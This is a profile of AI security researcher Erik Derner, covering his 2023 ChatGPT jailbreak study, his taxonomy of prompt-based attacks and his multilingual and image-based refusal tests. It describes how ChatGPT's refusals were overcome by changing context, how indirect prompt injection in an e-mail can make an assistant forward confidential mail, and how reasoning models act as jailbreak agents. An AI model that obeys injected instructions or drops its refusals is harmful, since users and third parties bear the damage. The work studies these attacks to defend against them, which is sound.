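# Erik Derner on security risk taxonomies and jailbreaking of large language models

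## Derner's path to language model security and the 2023 study of ChatGPT

Erik Derner is a Czech researcher in artificial intelligence at the Czech Technical University (CTU) in Prague. He trained as a roboticist, and since 2023 he has worked mostly on the security and social effects of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He published his first paper on their security in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote it with Kristina Batistič, an independent researcher in Ljubljana who became his regular co-author on the subject.

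### How a language model learns to refuse

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes which words are likely to come next, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. It learns to do this in pre-training, when it processes an enormous body of text and picks up the patterns of the language and much of what the texts are about. Pre-training doesn't require anyone to label the data by hand.

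A language model that has only been pre-trained makes a poor assistant, since it will continue a rude text rudely and may answer a question with more questions. Charles University's *Proč umí LLM česky?* (2024), a set of Czech lecture slides, divides the remaining work into three steps. First, people write between 100,000 and a million examples of good conversations, and developers train the model on them. Next, human raters talk to the model, which gives several answers to each message, and rank the answers from best to worst. Developers use these rankings to build a simulated user. In the last step, the model answers the simulated user, and training pushes it towards answers that a human rater would probably have liked. Engineers call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

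The same procedure trains the model to refuse some requests. If raters rank a polite refusal above instructions for burglary, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. It learns this tendency without storing a list of forbidden topics that a programmer could read or extend.

A safeguard is any training, filter or rule that should stop a model from giving harmful output, such as training it to refuse. Developers can also add an input filter that checks the user's message and an output filter that checks the answer before the user sees it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such layered systems as increasingly common. A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its safeguards should prevent. Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before somebody else does.

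### From robots to chatbots

Derner studied at CTU and defended his doctorate there in May 2022 under the roboticist Robert Babuška. In his thesis, *Data-efficient methods for model learning and control in robotics*, he looked for ways to build mathematical models of robots from very few measurements. Deep neural networks, the usual tool, need a lot of data and don't show engineers what they have learned. Derner used symbolic regression, which generates candidate formulas, keeps the ones that fit the data best and recombines them to produce an equation people can read. In a test on a real mobile robot, a few tens of well-chosen samples were enough to build a model that worked for a motion task. The thesis won two Czech awards. Derner returns to its criticism of "black-box" models in his security work, where it matters more.

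Derner's interest in how people relate to AI systems predates ChatGPT. His website lists a two-month stay in 2022 at ELLIS Alicante, a Spanish research foundation that studies AI and its effects on people, and a poster from that September on the benefits and risks of AI companions. He returned as a postdoctoral researcher in Nuria Oliver's team. ELLIS's profile *Erik Derner* dates the post from September 2023 to August 2025 and gives its subject as responsible language models, with the Valencian language as a case study. The ChatGPT paper slightly predates the post, and he gave a Prague affiliation on it. ELLIS Alicante's profile *Erik Derner* now describes him as a CTU researcher and an associate scientist of the foundation. He also co-leads the security and safety task in ELLIOT, a four-year European project with a €25 million grant and 30 partner organisations. According to CIIRC CTU's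 *ELLIOT*, the project is to build open models that handle text, images, video and sensor data together. His newest listed work, an October 2026 preprint with the doctoral student Diego Miguel Lozano and others, is about negation and antonyms in language model safety. Beyond security and bias, he has studied whether ChatGPT can judge personality from a person's writing and how language models respond to users in a mental health crisis.

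### Six risks

There was little research on ChatGPT's security when Derner and Batistič (2023) wrote *Beyond the Safeguards*. The closest study they found, by Daniel Kang and colleagues, used techniques from conventional computer security to bypass the filters, but did not cover the misuse of ChatGPT's ability to write code. Another author had surveyed 259 people about their views and tried a single request on ChatGPT.

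Derner and Batistič used the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, through its public web page. They wrote their messages by hand and published six selected exchanges with sensitive details masked. The paper gives no attack success rate because they did not run a fixed set of requests and count the outcomes. It presents the exchanges as part of a discussion of six risks, drawn partly from their own trials and partly from the literature and security news.

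| Risk | What Derner and Batistič warn of | Printed example |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Attackers can profile a company or an employee before they strike | ChatGPT lists software that a particular bank supposedly uses |
| Malicious text | Phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware), disinformation, spam, impersonation | ChatGPT writes a staff notice that could serve as a phishing e-mail |
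| Malicious code | Faster production of malware, code that hides its purpose or evades detection, help for novices | ChatGPT refuses, then supplies code to test for a known flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library |
| Disclosure of personal information | Leaks of contact details, recovery of training data, gossip about public figures | ChatGPT passes on rumours about a politician; separately, it "quotes" the last question it received |
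| Fraudulent services | Fake ChatGPT apps and websites that steal data or install malware | None |
| Unethical content | Racist, biased or otherwise offensive answers | ChatGPT refuses to disparage an ethnic group, then does so |

The list is organized by how someone might use ChatGPT or its name. This makes it easy to read, but it groups together quite different failures that need different remedies.

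ChatGPT answered the requests about the bank and the staff notice immediately, and no safeguard came into play. The notice contained hardly anything for a safeguard to catch, because a personnel department might write the same text, and the harm lies in the false sender and the attachment that the attacker adds afterwards. A filter strict enough to block it would also block the honest version, unless the filter had information about who was asking and why, which the text does not reveal. The bank example is also weaker than it looks. Derner and Batistič warn that such answers need fact-checking, and they do not report comparing this one with the bank's real systems. All the products on the list are common in the industry, so ChatGPT may have just named what banks tend to use.

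ChatGPT normally declined to discuss a politician's private life or to insult an ethnic group, but it did both after the user changed the context of the conversation. Derner and Batistič withheld the exact wording to prevent misuse. A better filter could help a good deal with failed refusals like these, because a filter that checks only the answer could catch a racist passage whatever came before it. The Log4j exchange is a less clear case of a failed refusal. The user's second request was milder than the first and asked for a way to find out whether a system has the flaw, which people who defend systems need. ChatGPT's answer may therefore not have been a failure, and a filter that blocked it would make defenders' work harder.

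ChatGPT also probably made up some of its answers. When Derner and Batistič asked for the latest question it had received, it replied with one about the meaning of life. As far as anyone knew, the system could not pass information between users' conversations in real time, so they suspected it had made the question up. They included the exchange because a user who believed the answer might well be upset. A filter for harmful content would let the answer through, since nothing in it is harmful. A special rule could stop ChatGPT from answering questions about other users, but the general solution is a model that makes fewer things up.

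The same doubt applies to the rest of the material on personal information. The rumours about the politician were vague and named nobody else. In their unrestricted trials, Derner and Batistič found that ChatGPT did not disclose private personal data; it repeated public information about private individuals, some of it apparently invented. Their experiments therefore did not demonstrate a leak, but they cite firmer evidence from earlier work, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered memorised text, including personal information, from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model.

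Fraudulent services do not require a flaw in the model. Criminals offered fake ChatGPT programs for Windows and Android, often promising free and unlimited access, and used them to collect card numbers and passwords or to install malware. They could have used the name of any popular product. App stores, browser makers and the police can act against this fraud, but changing ChatGPT's filters would not reduce it. The risk is worth warning the public about, but it is not evidence of how well the model's safeguards work.

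### Remedies, and why patches may not last

As defences, Derner and Batistič suggest that developers could block certain keywords in questions and answers, adapt the methods that protect software against injected code, or have another AI system check the output. Developers could also borrow techniques from data loss prevention tools, which companies use to detect confidential information leaving their systems. Derner and Batistič also call for constant monitoring, user feedback and open cooperation with outside researchers, and they advise users not to enter private data.

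Derner and Batistič tested none of these proposals, and some look much more promising than others. Keyword blocking is simple but crude. It would have missed the staff notice, which contains no suspicious word, and it would hinder people who discuss a dangerous subject for good reasons. Checking the output with AI is much better suited to the cases in which ChatGPT's refusals were overcome, and developers have since widely adopted it in the layered systems described above. Derner and Batistič acknowledge that tightening any of these safeguards risks making the model less useful. They also note that training requires people to label harmful answers by hand, which is tedious and can damage their mental health.

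They expected the exact prompts they had typed to stop working at some point after reports reached OpenAI. Their most important claim was that the risk of getting past the filters would probably remain even then, "due to the black-box nature of the underlying model." They don't spell out the reasoning, but it is easy to fill in. Training gives the model a tendency to refuse, but nobody can tell from its internals which wordings will defeat that tendency. A developer who learns of one such wording can train against it or filter it, but still can't know how many others there are.

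Derner and Batistič had modest evidence for this at the time. OpenAI put its next model, GPT-4, into ChatGPT on 14 March 2023, and preliminary trials suggested that their findings still held. Derner and co-authors returned to the same examples with GPT-4o in 2024. Wider testing has since given the prediction considerable support. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published a report based on two years of tests. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards had improved, but every system remained open to some kind of bypass. Known jailbreaks also sometimes go unpatched. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a publicly known jailbreak that worked unchanged on a model's successor.

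More recent results complicate this explanation. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. All four are black boxes in Derner and Batistič's sense, so opacity alone cannot explain how vulnerable a model is. It explains why a developer can hardly ever be certain that no jailbreak remains, but the difficulty of finding one seems to depend much more on what the developer has built, which Derner and Batistič had no means of measuring in their 2023 paper.

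### How far six exchanges can carry a conclusion

Derner and Batistič acknowledge that their results are limited to one version of ChatGPT and the filters in place that month. They add that other language models may carry different risks, and that controlled experiments with hand-written messages may miss much of what real attackers do.

The one racist answer printed in the paper is enough to prove that ChatGPT's safeguards did not reliably prevent racist output in early 2023. The paper makes that point well, and it was worth making quickly because the new product was already very widely used.

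Derner and Batistič present their work as an examination of how effective ChatGPT's filters are, which depends on how often the filters stop harmful requests. ChatGPT picks its words partly by chance, so it can refuse a message once and answer the same message the next time. If a request succeeds in its only trial, the standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even this interval assumes that the printed exchange was the first attempt. Derner and Batistič chose which cases to show and do not say how many attempts came before them, so a reader cannot tell whether a request works reliably or succeeded only after many failures.

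Derner and Batistič expect ChatGPT to make phishing e-mails quicker to write and freer of mistakes, and the staff notice is fluent. The study also leaves open whether it would fool more employees than a notice the attacker had written alone or copied from a real one. Answering that would require testing both kinds of notice on actual readers.

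## A classification of prompt-based attacks by target and by type of damage

The six risks that Derner and Batistič listed in 2023 mixed failures of ChatGPT's safeguards with frauds that merely used its name. To classify risks more strictly, they joined two researchers from CTU: Jan Zahálka, who works on the security of machine learning, and Robert Babuška, Derner's former doctoral supervisor. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2023), a preprint from November 2023, sorted attacks by target and attack type. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024), the version published in the journal IEEE Access in August 2024, also sorted them by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that information security protects, known as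 the CIA triad. The preprint's abstract does not mention the triad, but it already limits the subject to prompts, as the later title makes clear.

A prompt-based attack works only through the text passing between a user and a model. In this black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and has no access to the computers it runs on. Derner and colleagues leave out break-ins to those computers, direct edits to the model, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. They focus on prompt-based attacks because so many people can try them. Such an attack may take only a well-chosen message, without the technical skill needed for a conventional attack on a machine-learning system.

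### Who is the target, and what suffers

A prompt-based attack can target the user, the model or a third party. An attack on the user disrupts their exchange with the model. An attack on the model disrupts it or causes it to produce unintended output. An attack on a third party uses the model against someone outside the conversation.

Derner and colleagues define the CIA triad in terms of conversations with a model. Confidentiality means that only the authorised recipient can access the conversation. Integrity means that the conversation's content stays accurate, valid and complete. Availability means that authorised users can reach the model when they need it.

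| Target | Attack | What the attacker does | Property damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Prompt blocking | Intercepts and discards the user's message | Availability |
| User | Prompt tampering | Changes the message before it reaches the model | Integrity |
| User | Prompt bloating | Adds to the message so that the answer becomes uselessly long | Availability |
| User | Response blocking | Stops the answer from reaching the user | Availability |
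| User | Response tampering | Changes the answer on its way back | Integrity |
| User | Eavesdropping | Reads the messages and answers | Confidentiality |
| Model | Prompt injection | Makes the model carry out tasks it was not meant for | Integrity |
| Model | Data poisoning | Feeds the model false statements and feedback, hoping that the developer will train on them | None named in the description |
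| Model | Intensive prompts | Sends requests that take unusually heavy computation | Availability |
| Model | Model extraction | Tries to reconstruct the model's structure and parameters | Confidentiality |
| Model | Membership inference | Tries to find out whether particular data was in the training set | Confidentiality |
| Model | Information gathering (a kind of membership inference) | Draws out protected or sensitive information | Confidentiality |
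| Third party | Malicious text | Has the model write disinformation, offensive content, phishing e-mails or spam | Any of the three |
| Third party | Malicious code | Has the model write harmful software | Any of the three |
| Third party | Evasion of detection | Has the model write text that slips past filters or exploits flaws in software that reads text | Any of the three |

The second axis, type of damage, separates attacks that would otherwise look alike. Prompt tampering and prompt bloating both alter the user's message. In the paper's example of tampering, a lawyer asks for relevant precedents and the attacker changes the request so that the model invents some. The lawyer may not notice and rely on the false answer. Bloating buries the answer in so much clutter that the user can't use it, though the user notices the problem at once.

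The attacks on the user fit the paper's scope less well. To carry them out, an attacker must get between the user and the model, either by intercepting network traffic or by running a fake service that forwards the messages. Interception is a conventional cyber-attack and needs the skill that prompt-based attacks supposedly make unnecessary. Most of the defence is also conventional, such as using encrypted connections and genuine apps. Derner and colleagues demonstrated tampering and bloating by adding the malicious instructions to a harmless prompt themselves. This showed that ChatGPT obeyed the additions, but not that an outsider could have inserted them. Still, the paper sensibly classifies the fake ChatGPT apps as eavesdropping on users, whereas the 2023 study counted them as a weakness of the model.

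Data poisoning is another borderline case. Derner and colleagues exclude backdoors planted in training, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists poisoned data as one way to plant them. Whether a poisoned conversation belongs in Derner's classification therefore depends on the attacker's goal. It is also unclear which property the attack damages. Derner and colleagues describe the aim as making conversations unusable for training, which suggests a loss of availability, but a model trained on them would give wrong answers, which is a loss of integrity.

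Derner and his co-authors write that an attacker who succeeds at model extraction could create a copy of the model. This warning goes further than the evidence. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers who could only send queries to commercial language models worked out some internal dimensions and one layer, which leaks trade secrets but falls far short of a working copy.

### Old examples on a new model

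Derner and colleagues print six exchanges with the ChatGPT version of 13 May 2024, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four return to examples from 2023: the bank's software, the politician, the Log4j code and the staff notice. The other two, on prompt tampering and prompt bloating, are new. The authors concede that newer models may have different weaknesses, but they argue that finding risks in GPT-4o that they had already found in an early GPT-3.5 version supports the "timelessness" of their work.

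This is thin evidence for such a strong word. The two versions are fifteen months apart and come from one company, and the authors again don't say how many attempts each example took. Only the politician exchange clearly shows a safeguard failing. The staff notice does support a lasting point, because text that looks harmless will probably get past better safeguards too. The other repetitions are weak evidence of how long the findings will last.

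A classification can also become outdated while its examples still work. Derner and his co-authors built theirs around a person exchanging text with a chatbot, but assistants now read mail, search the web and run programs, which gives attackers routes that the classification barely covers. The repetition included only attacks that would not disrupt the model or break the law or the terms of use, so table entries such as data poisoning, intensive prompts and model extraction rest on other people's research.

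### Kill chains

Attackers can combine several attacks, each preparing the next, in what security specialists call a kill chain. In an example from Derner and colleagues, an attacker gets sensitive information about a company's key people from a language model, has the model write a phishing e-mail to one of them, and then gains access to the company.

The authors call the opening step "model manipulation", which is not one of their categories. By their definitions, it is information gathering that targets the model and damages confidentiality. If the attacker also has to overcome a safeguard, it involves prompt injection and a loss of integrity as well. The phishing e-mail is malicious text aimed at a third party, and it also threatens confidentiality because the attacker most likely wants a password. The break-in itself is a conventional cyber-attack and lies outside the classification.

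Splitting the campaign into steps lets a security team see where a language model helps the attacker and where the team's existing defences, such as a second login check, could still stop the attack. But the classification sorts single steps, so the "target" changes from the model to a third party even though the company is the intended victim throughout. Anyone who wants to record whom the whole campaign harmed has to note that separately.

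### Attacks with more than one place

Derner and colleagues aimed for a taxonomy that is mutually exclusive, with no attack in two categories, and comprehensive, with no attack left out. An assistant that manages someone's email makes both aims harder to meet. Suppose a stranger sends a message containing hidden instructions to forward confidential emails, and the assistant obeys. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read rather than addressing the model directly. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same text input and can mistake one for the other.

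If a stranger makes the model send out the user's letters, the attack could be classified as a loss of integrity for the model or, equally, as a loss of confidentiality for the user. Vassilev and colleagues note that the user is the one harmed in many such attacks.

Derner and his co-authors use "target" in two senses, so the mail assistant case can be classified in two ways. If the target is whatever the attacker manipulates, the stranger targets the model, the case is prompt injection, and the lost letters are a consequence. But this definition doesn't fit how they classify attacks that harm third parties. Someone who has ChatGPT write a phishing e-mail also manipulates the model, yet they name the recipient as the target because the recipient suffers the harm.

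They could also exclude the case, since the stranger's message does not strictly pass between the user and the model. That would keep the categories tidy but leave out an attack that matters a great deal for current products. The attack was already known when their paper appeared. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had described instructions hidden in web pages and other retrieved data in January 2024.

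In the exchange about the politician, ChatGPT followed role-playing instructions and produced details of a public figure's private life. Derner and colleagues class this as prompt injection and a loss of integrity, although disclosing private details would normally be a loss of confidentiality. The best defence of their choice is in their ethics statement, where they write that they did not use the model to actually disclose private information. If ChatGPT was repeating or inventing gossip, it revealed no secret but did break its own rules. Integrity is then the right label, but the paper's verbs, "divulge" and "disclose", are wrong. Anyone classifying a similar case would still have to find out whether the gossip was true, which is rarely clear from a transcript.

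Treating information gathering as a kind of membership inference is harder to defend. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, while a person who asks which software a bank uses wants the answer, whatever its source. The two are related when a model repeats memorised text. If it recites an obscure telephone number exactly, the number was very probably in its training data, and researchers who extracted memorised text from GPT-2 used membership inference to pick out the genuine passages. But a model can also guess, as it may have done about the bank, or reveal secrets that were never in its training data, such as the confidential instructions that a company gives its chatbot. Vassilev and colleagues' classification is better because it lists data extraction and membership inference separately.

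Within information gathering, Derner and his co-authors distinguish between attacks that trick a model into revealing what its developers told it to withhold and those that get it to reveal something sensitive that nobody thought to protect. Stronger refusals may help in the first case, but the second requires somebody to decide what counts as sensitive.

Finally, jailbreaking has no category of its own, although "jailbreak" is among the paper's index terms. A jailbreak that yields malware goes under malicious code, and one that yields personal data goes under information gathering. This is a reasonable choice, because a jailbreak can serve almost any end and particular techniques go out of date quickly. But Derner and colleagues define prompt injection as making a model do what it was not intended to do, which covers every jailbreak, so malware obtained by jailbreak belongs in two categories.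 They could use their kill chain to treat the jailbreak and the malware as separate steps. That would work in principle, as long as everyone who uses the classification splits attacks in the same way.

Cui and colleagues treat jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate categories. They define prompt injection as inserting text that replaces a system's task or exposes its instructions, and jailbreaking as building a scenario that leads the model to break its usage policy. This separation helps developers measure how often refusals fail. Derner's table instead groups a phishing notice that ChatGPT wrote without refusing with text that it produced only after a jailbreak, although the remedies are quite different.

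### The same e-mail in other classifications

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by whether the attacker wants to disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. They then add what the attacker must control, such as the training data or a document that the model will read. They list an attack several times if it can serve several goals, which makes the scheme untidy. They would classify the stranger's e-mail as an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy through control of a resource. This records both how the attack reached the model and what the user lost, which Derner's single label cannot do.

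They also discuss agents, programs that call a model repeatedly and let it use tools. The attacks are largely the same as for a chatbot, but someone who hijacks an agent may be able to run code or send data out of a company. Because no current defence stops every attack, they suggest that designers assume prompt injection is possible and limit the damage it can do. For example, designers can split the work among several models with different permissions, so that the model that reads a stranger's e-mail cannot forward messages.

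Cui and colleagues classify risks by the part of the system involved: the input, the language model, the output or the toolchain, which includes software, hardware and external tools. They trace a single risk to several parts, so a leak of private data may call for stronger defences against malicious prompts, training that protects privacy, and repairs to a faulty tool. This is more useful to an engineer than Derner's table because it shows what needs fixing and has a separate category for an agent's tools. Derner's table shows more clearly who is harmed, which matters more to users and policymakers.

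OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of security risks. Derner and his co-authors cite its 2023 edition for many of their entries. For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared experts' judgement with thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Its first place seems to reflect the experts' judgement more than the incidents, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded cases involve prompt injection.

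Excessive agency concerns the harm that a system with tools and permissions can do when it fails or someone manipulates it. Derner's table omits it because it is a design weakness, not an attack. The stranger's e-mail could fall under all three of OWASP's leading risks, so OWASP's list is poorly suited to classifying attacks. It is more useful to a company that is deploying agents and has to decide what to fix first.

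Derner's classification has had little recorded uptake. Delft University of Technology's page for the paper by Derner and colleagues lists four citations and 176 downloads. The citation count comes from a single database and the download count from a single university repository, and neither shows whether anyone has used the classification to sort real attacks.

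## How well refusals hold across languages, images and long conversations

The exchanges Derner published in 2023 and 2024 showed that a model's refusals could fail, but not how often. To measure this, Derner and Batistič sent three models the same harmful requests in seven languages, both as typed text and as pictures of text (*Beyond Words*, 2025).

They had reason to expect refusals to vary by language, because most of the examples from which models learn to refuse are in English. Lower-resource languages, such as Slovenian, also have comparatively little text available for training. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of refusals in Somali, says that Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating requests into such languages, and that a 2025 survey still found safety research strongly centred on English. Refusals could also be less reliable for images. A multimodal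 model accepts images as well as text and can read words in a picture, but it may not refuse a request in a picture that it would refuse if typed.

### The same request as text and as a picture

Derner and Batistič took their requests from AttaQ, a public collection of 1,402 harmful prompts in seven categories, including violence, discrimination and substance abuse. They drew three random samples of 140 prompts each, with 20 from each category, and translated them from English into German, French, Spanish, Czech, Slovenian and Valencian, the form of Catalan spoken around Valencia. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL. Each model received every prompt as text and as an image, both with and without a well-known type of jailbreak instruction. The images showed one line of black letters on white. This came to 35,280 conversations, each with one message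 and one answer.

There were too many answers to read comfortably by hand, so the researchers used GPT-4o as an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. For each conversation, it gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model had refused and another on whether it had produced something harmful or inappropriate. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer, and the refusal rate is the share that the model explicitly declined.

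When GPT-4.1 mini received Slovenian prompts as images instead of text, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 21% and the refusal rate fell from 79% to 54%. In a sample of 140 prompts, that is about 29 harmful answers instead of 3, and about 76 refusals instead of 111.

The two rates don't add up to 100%, because the judge assesses refusal and harm separately. An answer that gives harmless advice, misreads the request or just describes the picture is neither a refusal nor harmful. At least 19% of the Slovenian answers to text and at least 25% of those to images fell into this group. An answer can also count towards both rates, if the model declines but then supplies harmful material. The refusal rate alone would therefore have overstated the increase in harmful answers here, because refusals fell by 25 percentage points while harmful answers rose by 19.

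### Are lower-resource languages less protected?

Derner and Batistič conclude that images weaken safeguards, most of all in Slovenian, Czech and Valencian. Their figures for prompts without the jailbreak instruction largely support this, though each model behaves differently.

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini, text → image | Llama 4 Scout, text → image | Qwen2-VL, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
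| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| French | 1% → 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 7% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 4% → 19% | 2% → 22% |
| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 3% → 6% | 5% → 16% |
| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 5% → 22% | 9% → 29% |

*Attack success rates from* Beyond Words, *averaged over the three samples.*

When prompts were pictures of text, the three models gave harmful answers to an average of 18% to 24% of them in the three lower-resource languages and 4% to 10% in the other four. Typed prompts showed almost no such gap. GPT-4.1 mini gave harmful answers to 1% or 2% of them in every language, and Llama 4 Scout's rate was highest in English. Only Qwen2-VL's 9% in Slovenian suggests weaker protection in a lower-resource language. The study therefore supports the claim that lower-resource languages are less protected when prompts are pictures of text, but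 not that they are less protected in general.

Even when the prompts are images, the amount of training text can't fully explain the differences between languages. GPT-4.1 mini did worse in German than in Czech, and Llama 4 Scout handled Valencian about as well as French. Llama 4 Scout was also safer in English when the prompts were images, with refusals rising from 74% to 84%.

The jailbreak instruction nearly doubled Llama 4 Scout's attack success rate on typed English, from 11% to 21%, but GPT-4.1 mini refused more often with it, in every language and in both formats. OpenAI may have trained the model to recognise this kind of instruction, which would make refusal more likely.

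In languages with much less available text than Czech or Slovenian, models refuse far fewer harmful typed prompts than they do in English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini refused 47% of harmful prompts in English and 1% in Yoruba. Two Llama models and Aya 101, a multilingual model, refused none of the Yoruba prompts.

But English isn't always the safest language. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, compared US English with Mexican Spanish on 363 attack scenarios, using human translators and nine native-speaking raters for each language. They counted an attack as successful if a rater found the answer even mildly harmful. Overall, 27.8% of attacks succeeded in English and 22.6% in Spanish. For Pixtral Large, a French model, the rate was 50.5% in English and 32.0% in Spanish, while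 for Alibaba's Qwen Omni it was 31.2% in English and 35.6% in Spanish. Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish, so a company that chose between the two on English results alone would pick the worse one for its Spanish-speaking users.

The scenarios were written for English and may have lost some of their persuasive force in translation. Ford and colleagues reply that a general loss would have weakened every kind of attack, but attacks that used a harmful picture worked better in Spanish. This is a fair answer for the picture attacks, but particular verbal attacks may still have translated badly.

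### Low success without good protection

A model can also give few harmful answers because it doesn't understand the question. Makwana, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *MLingualFC*, turned harmful requests into flowcharts in several languages and showed them to three small multimodal models. One model, Pangea, gave harmful answers to at most 2% of the Punjabi flowcharts, but to 52% of the requests when they were typed in Punjabi. Makwana and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to read the charts. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern, with low attack success in several languages but no increase in refusals, and calls it "robustness-by-failure".

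A model may give few harmful answers because it refuses the requests or because it does not understand them. The refusal rate helps to tell which, so it is useful to report both rates. Llama 4 Scout gave harmful answers to 6% of the Valencian images and refused 77% of them, so it must have understood most of them. GPT-4.1 mini's Slovenian results are less clear, because it may have misread the images in some of the cases where it neither refused nor gave a harmful answer. A model that read Slovenian images better might have given more harmful answers.

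This problem is probably worse in other scripts. Derner and Batistič tested only languages written in the Latin alphabet, and they acknowledge that results may differ for Arabic, Hindi or Chinese. The flowchart study suggests that results can differ widely even between two Indian languages. Google's Gemma 4 gave harmful answers to between 60% and 74% of the Hindi charts, depending on layout, but to no more than 15% of the Punjabi ones.

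### Translation and the judge

Derner and Batistič translated the prompts by machine and checked only some of them, although between them they speak all seven languages. The Valencian prompts went through two machine translations, because the tool worked from the Spanish version. Bad translations could skew the results in either direction, by making a request harmless or by hiding its intent from the safeguards.

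Translation errors alone can hardly explain the effect of images, since the typed and image versions of the prompts contained the same translated words. GPT-4.1 mini refused 79% of the typed Slovenian prompts, so most of them were clear enough to recognise as harmful. Translation errors are more likely to distort comparisons between languages. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) first tested commercial chatbots automatically in four African languages and then had native speakers attack them, which raised the average jailbreak rate from 59.8% to 75.8%. They attribute the increase to the better language, though the native speakers may also have adapted better to the chatbots' replies. Either way, automated tests with machine translation may make a model look safer than it is.

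Relying on a single judge, GPT-4o, matters most where the rates are low. Derner and Batistič read some of its verdicts and found them accurate overall, but they give no figure for agreement. In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) checked a newer judge, GPT-5, against people and found 95.8% agreement in English and 91.4% in Finnish. If GPT-4o makes mistakes at a similar rate, the difference between 1% and 5% in typed text means very little, but the rise from 2% to 21% is much too large to dismiss as judging error. The three samples gave similar results, so the choice of prompts mattered little, but a judge that misreads Slovenian would misread it in all three.

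### Is a picture of a sentence a fair test?

Shi and colleagues criticise *Beyond Words* for relying on pictures of text and for not pairing each picture with a question about it, as real users often do. Their benchmark has 100,440 image-question pairs in ten languages. The harm is mainly in the image in half of the pairs and mainly in the text in the other half. When it was mainly in the image, attacks succeeded slightly more often in English and Chinese (34.4%) than in the other eight languages (31.7%). When it was mainly in the text, they succeeded less often in English and Chinese (44.1%) than in the other eight (47.9%).

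This seems to contradict Derner and Batistič's result, but the two studies group languages differently. Shi and colleagues count German, French and Spanish among the less-resourced languages, while Derner and Batistič treat German and Spanish as well-resourced. The differences in the rate are also small, and Shi and colleagues suspect that weaker reading of images lowers it outside English and Chinese.

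They are right that *Beyond Words* is narrow in scope, since we can learn little from a line of black type about photographs, diagrams or pictures whose meaning depends on the question beside them. But it is better controlled than the larger benchmark. Derner and Batistič compared the same sentence in two formats, so any difference in results must come from the format. The two halves of the larger benchmark contain different requests, which may differ in how hard they are to refuse.

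### Proposed remedies

Derner and Batistič propose four remedies but do not test them. Developers could extract the text from an image and run it through their ordinary text filters, train models to refuse harmful requests in any format, add safeguards for particular languages, or have people review images flagged by an automatic filter.

Extracting the text from images is the most obvious remedy for GPT-4.1 mini, which handled the same requests very well when they were typed. It would help less where the text safeguards are weak or where software reads the script badly, and it can't catch harmful images that contain no text.

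Better protection for smaller languages may not require much training data in each of them. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a small Llama model to refuse in one language at a time. Across languages, attacks succeeded least often after training in English and most often after training in Latvian or Lithuanian. Closely related languages, such as Polish and Czech, also seemed to benefit from each other's training. But on a larger Llama model, English-only training worked less well in lower-resource languages, so developers would still have to test each language.

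### When a model does the persuading

*Beyond Words* gave each model one message, but real users can argue, rephrase and try again, and so can another model. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) studied attacks by large reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Nature Communications published the study in February 2026. The study should not be treated as mainly Derner's work. Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart is the first author and Derner the second, and the article names one task that Derner certainly did, scoring 100 answers by hand along with his two co-authors.

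Four reasoning models each tried to get nine target models to fulfil 70 harmful requests in ten-turn conversations. Three LLM judges scored every answer from 0 to 5, with 5 meant only for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The judges' average scores agreed closely with the authors' own scores on 100 answers, a firmer check than the one in *Beyond Words*.

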